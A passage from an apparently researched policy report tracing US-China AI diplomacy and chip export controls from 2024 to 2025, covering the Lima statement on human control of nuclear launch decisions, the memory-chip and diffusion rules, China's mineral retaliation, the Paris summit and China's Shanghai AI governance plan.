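Little in China's conduct that year pointed to an agreement. On 17 July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on further arms control consultations with the United States, blaming continued American arms sales to Taiwan. In June alone, the United States had announced sales of $300 million in spare parts for fighter aircraft and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that the two sides had met once, on 6 November 2023, and that Washington had offered another round. Kulacki (2024) suspected in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* that disappointment with earlier talks also played a part.

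Less than two months later, on 9 and 10 September, South Korea hosted the second summit on military AI, after the one in The Hague. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, 96 countries attended and 61 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that China sent a delegation and joined the ministers' session but did not endorse the text. The blueprint was still not legally binding, but officials described it as more action-oriented than the call to action that China had endorsed in 2023, according to Joyce Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*.

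The blueprint also had a clause on nuclear weapons, which Fortune used for its headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline is a little unfair, because the clause was one of many and China may have objected to others.

Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, has made the most direct argument that the US chip controls held back China's engagement. In APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that China wanted to delay joining international regulation partly to protest the controls. He also thought Beijing feared that accepting the nuclear principle would bring pressure to reveal more about its weapons and command systems.

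If China was mainly protesting the chip controls, it should have held out until Washington relaxed them. If it was worried about transparency, it might have accepted a text that asked for less. In Lima, it accepted a narrower text while the controls were still in place.

### Two years of American requests

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The United States then tried to persuade other countries to do the same, and included the commitment in its February 2023 declaration on military AI. That June, Jake Sullivan announced that he would seek a worldwide agreement, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

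Other governments besides China were wary of the nuclear clause. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that the United States dropped it from its declaration that November. An American under secretary of state said the subject needed more discussion and that officials did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block" for countries considering the rest of the declaration.

Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, a former US official told Breaking Defense (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023) that any agreement with the Chinese would be "low-hanging fruit", and experts thought a pledge on nuclear command might qualify. The presidents did not agree on a pledge or set up formal talks on the subject, and Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi. Lawfare offered two explanations. The United States had already bound itself,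 so it had no new concession to offer. Beijing may also have thought less of the idea because a rival had proposed it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation.

China had asked for human control of weapon systems since 2021, and its UN ambassador repeated the request in March 2024. Analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that they thought China already agreed with Washington on the norm, though one expected other disputes to make China reluctant to say so (*Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*). On 2 May an American official publicly encouraged China and Russia to match the US commitment, according to Arms Control Today's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. A report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn says the Geneva talks on AI later that month are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions.

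There is no public account of what changed between September and November. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter reminded Sullivan of the Seoul refusal and asked whether China's position had changed. Sullivan referred the question to Beijing and added only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside". The timing probably helped, because Biden had nine weeks left in office and a short statement at his last meeting with Xi let both leaders present the relationship as stable before Donald Trump took over.

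### The readouts from Lima

Both governments reported that the presidents had agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not mention AI, and its connection to AI comes from its place in the readouts, directly after a passage on the subject. The presidents affirmed a need without promising to do or refrain from anything in particular.

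The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an official readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later, according to the times on its website, the ministry posted a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
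|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control, same wording | Human control, same wording |
| AI risk | Address risks and improve AI safety | Not mentioned | Deal with risks and make AI safer |
| Military AI | Weigh the risks and develop it prudently and responsibly | Not mentioned | Almost the same as the American wording |
| Technology controls | Needed to protect US security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment" | A pretext to "constrain and contain other countries" | The same complaint, introduced as American "suppression" |

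Beijing probably accepted the language on AI risk and military AI, even though the official Chinese readout omits it, because the overview matches the White House version almost clause by clause. Either the readout was shortened, or its drafters thought risk mattered less to their audience than cooperation. Both Chinese accounts include the nuclear sentence.

Xi strongly attacked the chip controls while agreeing to the nuclear statement. In the readout, he called containing China "unwise, unacceptable and bound to fail" and named China's right to development as one of four red lines. He also criticised the controls in his opening remarks, before the reporters left, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). He rejected "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's own term for its policy of strict limits on a small number of technologies. Sullivan replied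 that the administration would keep this policy until it left office and recommend it to its successors. Xi therefore had no reason to expect the nuclear statement to bring any relief on chips.

### What human control leaves open

Governments rely on nuclear command, control and communications systems, known as NC3, to detect an attack, assess it, present options to the leader and transmit orders. The Lima sentence covers one part of this process. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* also distinguishes that part from the rest, and adds that both countries have been exploring AI elsewhere in these systems.

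Suppose an AI system reads radar and satellite data and wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a second system ranks a quick launch as the best response. A president with a few minutes to decide accepts both outputs and orders the launch. This would be consistent with the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. The American, British and French commitment of 2022 also requires human control over "informing" the decision, which is what both systems did. The Seoul blueprint used similar language. If Zhao is right that China worries about scrutiny of its command systems, the absence of this language from the Lima statement could explain why China accepted the principle there two months after staying out of the Seoul blueprint.

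The danger in that example is realistic. Developers have very little data from real nuclear crises to train or test such a system, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* explains, so a system that performs well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats. Officers under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's. Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) wrote in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that managing AI in nuclear command would take more than keeping a person in the decision.

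The presidents also did not define "human control". It could mean that a person must approve each action (a human "in the loop") or only that a person watches and can intervene ("on the loop"). Almost a year later, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found that countries still had no shared understanding of these terms and that their positions were often unclear.

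The statement also contains no means of verification. To check compliance, the United States and China would each have to give the other's inspectors access to some of its most secret software. Either side could still change the software after the inspectors left.

### Why some called it a first

Sullivan correctly told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement together before. The United States had made it alone or with allies, and China had spoken only of weapon systems in general. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called the statement a big victory for Biden. Sullivan was more restrained, saying he did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described the danger as two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" about either, which the statement began to address.

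MacCarthy and Schonander disagree, arguing that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other decided. In their view, the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a policy paper China's State Council Information Office published a year after Lima, supports this reading. It describes a highly centralised nuclear command under the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi leads the armed forces. Leaders who keep such close control were unlikely to delegate a launch to a machine.

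The statement was new diplomatically, but as far as outsiders can tell, it changed almost nothing militarily. It still counts as engagement, because China had declined for a year to make it with the United States, then did so while two rounds of chip rules were in force and it was still refusing ordinary arms control talks.

### San Francisco without China

On 20 November, four days after the Lima meeting, the United States opened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They discussed common approaches to risk assessment and the results of a first joint testing exercise.

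MacCarthy and Schonander regret that Washington did not invite China. The presidents had just affirmed the need to improve AI safety and international cooperation, and the safety network was the most practical forum for both. One possible reason for leaving China out is that the members wanted to share test results with security implications. The American institute, like BIS, was part of the Commerce Department, so within two weeks the same department convened the network without China and tightened the chip rules against it.

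### The memory limit

The rules of 2 December closed a large gap in the earlier rounds, which had dealt mainly with processors, by restricting high-bandwidth memory. Slow memory leaves a processor idle, just as slow links between chips do. High-bandwidth memory avoids this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that this memory makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

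Huawei could design its own AI processors, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could manufacture them. But they still bought high-bandwidth memory abroad. Three companies dominate the market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. CSIS names Samsung as Huawei's most notable supplier.

The limit uses a measure called memory bandwidth density, which is the number of gigabytes the memory can transfer each second divided by the area of the stack in square millimetres. A stack of 100 square millimetres that transfers 300 gigabytes a second has a density of 3.0, and one of the same size that transfers 400 has a density of 4.0. BIS set the limit at 3.3, so the faster stack needs a licence, which officials will presumably refuse. Companies may still sell the slower one, but only directly to its final user, who may not put it into AI chips. In practice, the limit separates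 HBM2, a type of memory introduced in 2016, from all later types.

BIS applied the limit to South Korean memory through a foreign direct product rule, which covered Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American machines. The limit also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as the limits on processors had since 2023.

### Tools, software and 140 companies

The rest of the package was meant to keep China from making the restricted chips and memory itself. BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software for developing or producing chips. Some of the machines help make the tiny vertical connections between the layers of a memory stack. Others help with multipatterning, in which a factory exposes the same layer of a chip several times to draw finer lines than its machines could in one exposure. SMIC had relied on this technique to make advanced chips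 for Huawei without the best Dutch machines.

BIS also extended its controls over foreign toolmakers, so that a chipmaking machine built outside the United States could fall under American rules if it contained even one chip made with American equipment. CSIS points out that this could in principle cover every chipmaking machine in the world, including those that Chinese companies built with Chinese chips. BIS could hardly enforce the rule inside China, and CSIS thinks the real targets were companies in allied countries. Dutch and Japanese firms could still export from their own countries under their governments' equivalent controls, but not from a factory in a third country. South Korea had no equivalent controls and got no exemption.

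Finally, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, mostly Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies, and some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It had added 13 in October 2023. CSIS reports that SMIC, Huawei and others had used shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment, which helps explain the length of the new list.

CSIS called the controls a "bombshell" and thought that successfully cutting off the memory chips would devastate China's AI ambitions. This round targeted China's ability to do without Nvidia. Of the rules issued under Biden, it was among the more likely to make Beijing reconsider its talks with Washington.

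### China's answer in minerals

China's commerce ministry responded the next day, 3 December, by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard industrial materials to the United States. China dominates the supply of the first three, and manufacturers use antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China had already required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023 and for antimony since September 2024, but those rules applied to buyers in every country. The ministry also warned companies in other countries not to pass the materials on to American buyers. China calls similar restrictions by BIS illegal "long-arm jurisdiction".

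China's retaliation was much quicker and more direct than in 2022 or 2023, and officials must have prepared it in advance. The press had reported since the summer that Washington was considering limits on memory chips, so Xi very probably knew that another round of controls was coming when he agreed to the nuclear launch statement in Lima.

Beijing did not extend the retaliation to AI governance. On the day of the mineral ban, its ambassador was in New York for the first meeting of China's Group of Friends on AI capacity building, which American diplomats also attended. China kept its response close to the original grievance, as it had in July, when it put off talks on weapons in response to weapons sales to Taiwan. In December it responded to limits on chip materials and machines by restricting chip materials, and left AI safety alone.

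### What became of the commitment

Neither government appears to have withdrawn the Lima statement, but China would have gained very little by doing so. Withdrawing it would have suggested that Beijing might let a machine start a nuclear war because Washington had restricted memory chips. That would have hurt China's reputation far more than it pressured the United States. The statement's survival is therefore weaker evidence of China's tolerance of chip controls than the 16-day gap between the statement and the chip rule might suggest.

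The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported at the time that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to more talks or action, and Sullivan declined to predict any further steps. None followed before Biden left office. The chip rule may have contributed, but it came only seven weeks before the inauguration, and the second round of AI talks had already failed to take place before December.

A year later, on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly held the closest thing to a vote on the principle. In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China abstained, and the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against.

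China's abstention was consistent with the Lima statement, because the resolution went well beyond the decision to launch and pressed nuclear powers to publish their policies. RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. The three Western ones complained that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in these systems. The United States went further than China and voted against the resolution, though it did not object to human control either.

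The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, and the United Nations record does not list China as opposing or abstaining. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Washington had supported a similar text in 2024 but now feared that this one would be a first step towards centralised global control of the technology.

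In its arms control paper, published four days before those votes, China said it was improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response. AI could shape a leader's decision in all of these areas, and the Lima sentence does not cover them. Beijing also insisted that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions matters most. It repeated the complaint about a "small yard with high fences", this time accusing a handful of countries of restricting the peaceful use of technology in the name of non-proliferation.

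## January to May 2025: worldwide chip limits and the Paris summit

On 13 January 2025, six weeks after the memory chip rule and a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS released its AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Four weeks later, China sent a vice premier to the AI summit in Paris, signed the summit's statement and presented its own counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May, but it had already tightened the controls on China in other ways.

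### Three tiers of countries

BIS sorted countries into three tiers, which the Congressional Research Service describes as follows:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners | No licence needed |
| Second | Most of the rest of the world | Licences usually approved, within limits on total computing power |
| Third | Including China, Russia and North Korea | Presumption of denial |

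Buyers in the second tier could still get many chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence. For larger orders, ordinary buyers in each country shared a cap of about 50,000 chips. The United States would double a country's cap if its government agreed to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years.

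The Bureau of Industry and Security set the country caps in total processing performance, the score it had used since 2022 (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 16 × 989 = 15,824. A cap of 50,000 H100s is therefore about 790 million, which would also have let a country buy about 158,000 of the older A100s instead. This cap is plenty for hospitals and universities, but only about a fourteenth of the computing power of the largest AI data centre known at the end of 2025.

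BIS also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without training it. The restriction covered only the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, not models whose weights anyone can download. Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model with downloadable weights.

### Why the rule reached beyond China

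BIS already refused most licences for China, so the diffusion rule changed little for a Chinese company ordering directly from Nvidia. Its main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips through other countries or renting computing power from foreign data centres, a practice BIS had left unrestricted in 2023. The White House also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and the most advanced models to be trained in the United States.

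The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warned that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. The Bletchley Declaration had named much the same dangers. The US government was now using some of the concerns shared in the safety talks to justify withholding chips, so the chip rules and the talks were less separate than in 2022.

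The Bureau of Industry and Security issued other measures the same week. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) lists tighter limits on advanced chips from contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, and 27 additions to the Entity List, 25 of them based in China. One was Zhipu, the Chinese company that had signed the Seoul summit's safety commitments. The bureau accused Zhipu and nine other companies, most with Zhipu in their names, of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research.

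### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February. China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, as Xi Jinping's special representative, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). He ranked far above the vice-minister who had gone to Bletchley, but Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several side events, describes the government delegation as quite low-key.

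At the Paris summit, China and more than 60 other participants readily agreed to a nonbinding text. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) reports that the signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe, trustworthy, and sustainable for people and the planet. The United States and Britain declined to sign.

The United States and Britain seem to have had nearly opposite reasons for not signing the summit statement. According to a broadcast report on the website of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the statement antagonised the US government with its references to diversity, gender and disinformation, and put off the British government by leaving out the risks from smarter-than-human AI that governments had discussed at Bletchley. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about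 safety".

Counting signatures would rank China above Britain on AI safety, even though Britain apparently refused to sign partly because the text contained too little about safety. China's record also suggests caution about treating its signature as a sign of concern for safety. It signed the Paris statement, which left out severe risks, but nine months earlier in Seoul it had stayed out of a ministers' statement that described them in some detail. China also gained something by signing in Paris. *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025), a China Daily article, presented the American absence as making Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant.

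Zhang's rank is better evidence than the signature, because Beijing could have sent someone more junior to a summit held four weeks after the diffusion rule. But he was unlikely to have to accept limits on Chinese AI. Global Times' *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* noted before the summit that new regulation was not on the agenda.

Two Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, made a more specific promise on the sidelines of the Paris summit, less than a month after BIS had listed Zhipu. They signed the Seoul commitments, under which developers set risk thresholds at which they must take safety measures. These commitments were also voluntary, but they did concern the development of advanced models.

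### China's AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the coalition of institutes and experts that represents China abroad, debuted at the summit. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

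Several of the people behind the association have warned about severe AI risks for years. Andrew Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, has signed international statements on extreme risks. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, promoted the association in Paris and said there that AI safety governance should rise above geopolitical interference, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

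The association can speak for China at meetings and advise the government, but it does not appear to test models itself. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had a separate budget or staff, while Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Some members run their own tests, including on whether a model will help users make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. The association has no power to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model that fails a test.

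The association's six proposals in Paris went well beyond the statement China signed there. They included agreeing on "red lines" and making sure that the world could stop dangerous models from spreading. In the English text, the association also proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese text mentions only early warnings, not thresholds. The association did not complain about chip restrictions in any of the proposals. Its ties to the government are loose enough for Beijing to get credit for the proposals without having to adopt them.

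The chip rules of December and January neither prompted nor stopped the association. Chinese experts had publicly discussed the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024, and that September Zeng showed a slide at the UN naming a very similar network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the launch as a bid for a place in international discussions, after other countries had set up their network of institutes without China.

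### The listing of the Beijing Academy

On 25 March, six weeks after the summit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 80 organisations to the Entity List, including BAAI, one of the association's members (*Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). More than 50 of the 80 were Chinese, according to Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. BIS listed 12 over advanced AI and supercomputers, including six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. Most of the others had alleged links to hypersonic weapons, nuclear programmes, quantum technology or the training of Chinese military pilots.

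In its formal notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses BAAI of acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The notice does not describe the evidence. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that BAAI called the decision unjustified and asked Washington to reverse it, citing its open research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety. This does little to answer the charge, since an institute can discuss safety with foreigners and also work for the armed forces.

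Americans can still attend a BAAI conference or read its papers under the listing, because published research falls outside US export rules. But an American laboratory that wants to send BAAI equipment or unpublished software for testing models may need a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. Lawyers may also advise universities to avoid even contacts that are legal. The controls can therefore reduce AI safety engagement without any decision by the Chinese government.

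There is little evidence that this happened to BAAI. A month after the listing, The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that it would make international cooperation on AI risks harder, and Singer and colleagues thought it could create barriers for the association's members. Both were forecasts, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of BAAI's foreign visitors or joint projects before and after the listing. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but that work may predate the listing. According to Elmgren, Singer and Guest's *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), the association as a whole still had foreign counterparts to meet at the Shanghai AI conference that summer.

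### The H20, Huawei's chips and the end of the diffusion rule

In April, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The chip's published speed is about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This gives it a score of 2,368 under the October 2023 rule, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have required notice of a sale. But Nvidia had fitted it with fast memory, which made it well suited to inference, or running trained models for users. The licence requirement hurt Chinese companies that wanted to offer AI services, as well as those training new models, until the government let sales resume that summer.

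The obvious replacement was Huawei's Ascend series. On 13 May, BIS published guidance on three of these chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS argued that Huawei had probably developed or produced them in violation of US export controls, so anyone using them risked breaking General Prohibition 10. That prohibition bars people from dealing in goods they know are connected to an export violation. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concluded that the guidance amounted to a ban on using, selling, financing or servicing the chips, even for people outside the United States. BIS could do little about Huawei chips in Chinese data centres, but it could deter foreign buyers and banks.

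On the same day, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before most companies would have had to comply. The Trump administration called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Allies and American AI companies had argued that it would make the United States less competitive. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS did not formally repeal it until late 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

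The withdrawal did little to help Chinese buyers, who still faced a presumption of denial for the best chips. It mattered more to second-tier countries and to Chinese companies hoping to rent computing power there. On balance, the controls on China were tighter at the end of May than at the start of January.

### No talks with Washington

The two governments still held no official AI talks during these months. The US government had lost interest in the subject. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office, and the founding director of the US AI safety institute resigned soon afterwards. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, was still calling for cooperation in March, when he compared the development of AI to opening Pandora's box.

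Chinese domestic policy also showed concern about risk. In April the Politburo held its second study session on AI. Singer and colleagues quote the official summary as warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calling for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This domestic attention makes it harder to dismiss the safety language in Paris as a show for foreigners.

China's conduct in Paris is evidence only of its response to the December and January rules, because the March listings, the H20 restriction and the Ascend guidance came later. No AI summit took place that spring at which Beijing could have reacted to those later measures. China's May workshop on AI capacity building was under way when BIS published the Ascend guidance, and it continued for four more days. This shows some continuity, but it is weak evidence because Beijing would have gained nothing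 by ending the workshop early over a warning about Huawei's chips.

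## July to October 2025: the Shanghai action plan and a changing chip policy

US chip policy towards China changed direction more than once in the second half of 2025. In mid-July the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, three months after stopping sales. On 29 September it extended the Entity List to thousands of subsidiaries, and on 30 October it agreed to suspend that change for a year. During the same period China published a thirteen-point plan for governing AI, proposed a new international organisation and backed two new UN bodies.

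### The H20 returns to China

Late on 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was applying for licences to sell the H20 in China and that the US government had assured it they would be granted soon. The next day the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained the decision to Reuters: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). China dominates the market for rare earths, metals used in magnets, phones, cars and weapons. It had halted exports earlier in the year over its tariff dispute with Trump, and American manufacturers needed the magnets.

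Biden's officials had refused this kind of exchange before the Geneva talks. The Trump administration's trades went beyond the H20. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports, and reportedly held back other controls during the tariff talks.

The administration also had a commercial reason. Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted China's developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he did not want Huawei to set the world's standard, according to Fortune (2025). The H20 suited this purpose because it works with Nvidia's software, which most AI developers already use. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the decision. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at a Washington advisory firm, told Reuters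 that a million H20s could let China significantly narrow the American lead, or even overtake the United States.

BIS approved the sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The same terms applied to a chip made by Nvidia's rival AMD. The Congressional Research Service says the terms may conflict with the US Constitution's ban on export taxes and with a separate law that bars BIS from charging fees for licences.

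The Chinese government did not welcome the reversal. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated its complaint that others were using technology and trade to "maliciously blockade and suppress China". Chinese companies rushed to order the H20, but the internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the chip, and in August officials urged companies to avoid it. In September the regulator effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

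The Congressional Research Service thinks Beijing may use its security concerns to press Nvidia for technical details and better chips. China was also reportedly asking Washington to relax the limits on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own processors. Beijing thus refused part of the relief on offer while seeking memory that would make it less dependent on Nvidia. It seems to object to needing American permission at least as much as to the number of chips it can get.

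### The American plan of 23 July

The Trump administration published its *AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It includes sections on exporting American AI to allies, enforcing the chip controls more strictly and countering "Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The administration was therefore treating international AI forums as a place to compete with China. Three days later, China proposed a forum of its own.

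The administration still paid attention to the dangers of AI. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had replaced the US AI safety institute, to evaluate advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The administration expected the risks in American models to appear later in those of foreign adversaries. That could have been a reason to exchange findings with Beijing, but the plan gave the work to American agencies and companies. It also told CAISI to examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors.

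The Chinese plan's release three days after the American one is weak evidence that it was a reply. Trump had ordered his plan in January with a 180-day deadline, which fell in late July, and Shanghai holds its AI conference every July. Chinese officials could hardly have written and cleared thirteen points in three days, though they had known for months that an American plan was coming.

### The thirteen points

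The Shanghai plan, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), came out on 26 July at the World AI Conference. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that the conference "adopted" it, but the plan, like the 2024 Shanghai Declaration, lists no signatories.

| Subject | Points | What the plan asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10, with parts of 5, 9 and 12 | Risk assessment, testing, traceability, emergency response |
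| Development and use | 1, 2, 3 and 9 | Innovation, AI in industry and public services |
| Infrastructure and resources | 4, 6 and 7 | Computing power, data centres, data, energy |
| Openness and supply | 2 and 5 | Fewer technology barriers, open-source sharing, compatible products |
| Rules and institutions | 8, 11 and 13 | Technical standards, UN bodies, dialogue among companies and researchers |
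| Capacity building | 12 | Joint laboratories, training and infrastructure for developing countries |

Point 10 is the only one wholly about safety. It asks countries to assess the risks of AI promptly and take measures that target the ones they find. They would sort AI into categories and tiers, so that, for example, a system running a power grid would face closer supervision than one recommending films. They would also build a system for testing AI, share information about threats and develop their emergency response. China suggests exploring ways to trace AI services, which would help investigators find the source of a fake video or malicious code.

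The plan's other safety proposals appear in points about other subjects. It says that governments using AI in hospitals, schools and transport should regularly assess its safety, and that open-source communities should have technical safety guidelines. The second proposal addresses a small part of the conflict between openness and control, which the 2023 Initiative had ignored. The passage on capacity building mentions platforms for the "mutual recognition" of safety assessments. If two countries recognised each other's assessments, a developer whose model had passed in one would not have to repeat the process in the other. This would save money for countries that cannot afford their own testers. It would also help Chinese companies sell abroad if their customers' governments accepted Chinese test results.

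China had already called for tiered testing and traceable systems in the 2023 Initiative. The Shanghai plan's calls for emergency response and the sharing of threat information were new, and the call for emergency response echoes the Politburo's April study session. But the plan leaves out several of the Initiative's passages, including those on military AI, terrorists and keeping AI under human control at all times, and it keeps "controllability" only as a general principle.

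The plan's treatment of severe risks is also no closer to the Bletchley Declaration's. It does not mention biological weapons or AI that escapes human oversight, and it leaves out the red lines and early warning thresholds that China's own safety association had proposed in Paris five months earlier. It still does not specify who would run the tests or what should happen to a model that fails.

The 2025 plan's wording on supply is milder than the Initiative's. It omits the objections to monopolies and coercive measures and does not mention supply chains. It calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to allow the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". Limiting this to "non-sensitive" resources is a large concession, because each government can decide what is sensitive, and Washington has always justified the chip rules by arguing that advanced chips are sensitive.

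### Li Qiang on chips

Premier Li Qiang opened the conference in front of more than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organisations, according to China Daily. He named three risks: hallucination (a model presenting invented facts as true), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI. He said society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security.

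Li addressed chips more directly than the plan did, though he did not name the United States. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In the account carried by Chronicle.lu, he listed an insufficient supply of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent among the challenges. w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* likewise calls them bottlenecks. Sobhan's (2025) *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* instead reports that Li warned of a chip shortage if access to AI did not stay open. The accounts of an existing shortage are more plausible, because Chinese companies were already short of the best chips.

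He made this remark even though Washington had agreed less than two weeks earlier to resume H20 sales. But he spoke of a shortage and did not accuse anyone of containment, so his language was milder than what Xi had told Biden in Lima.

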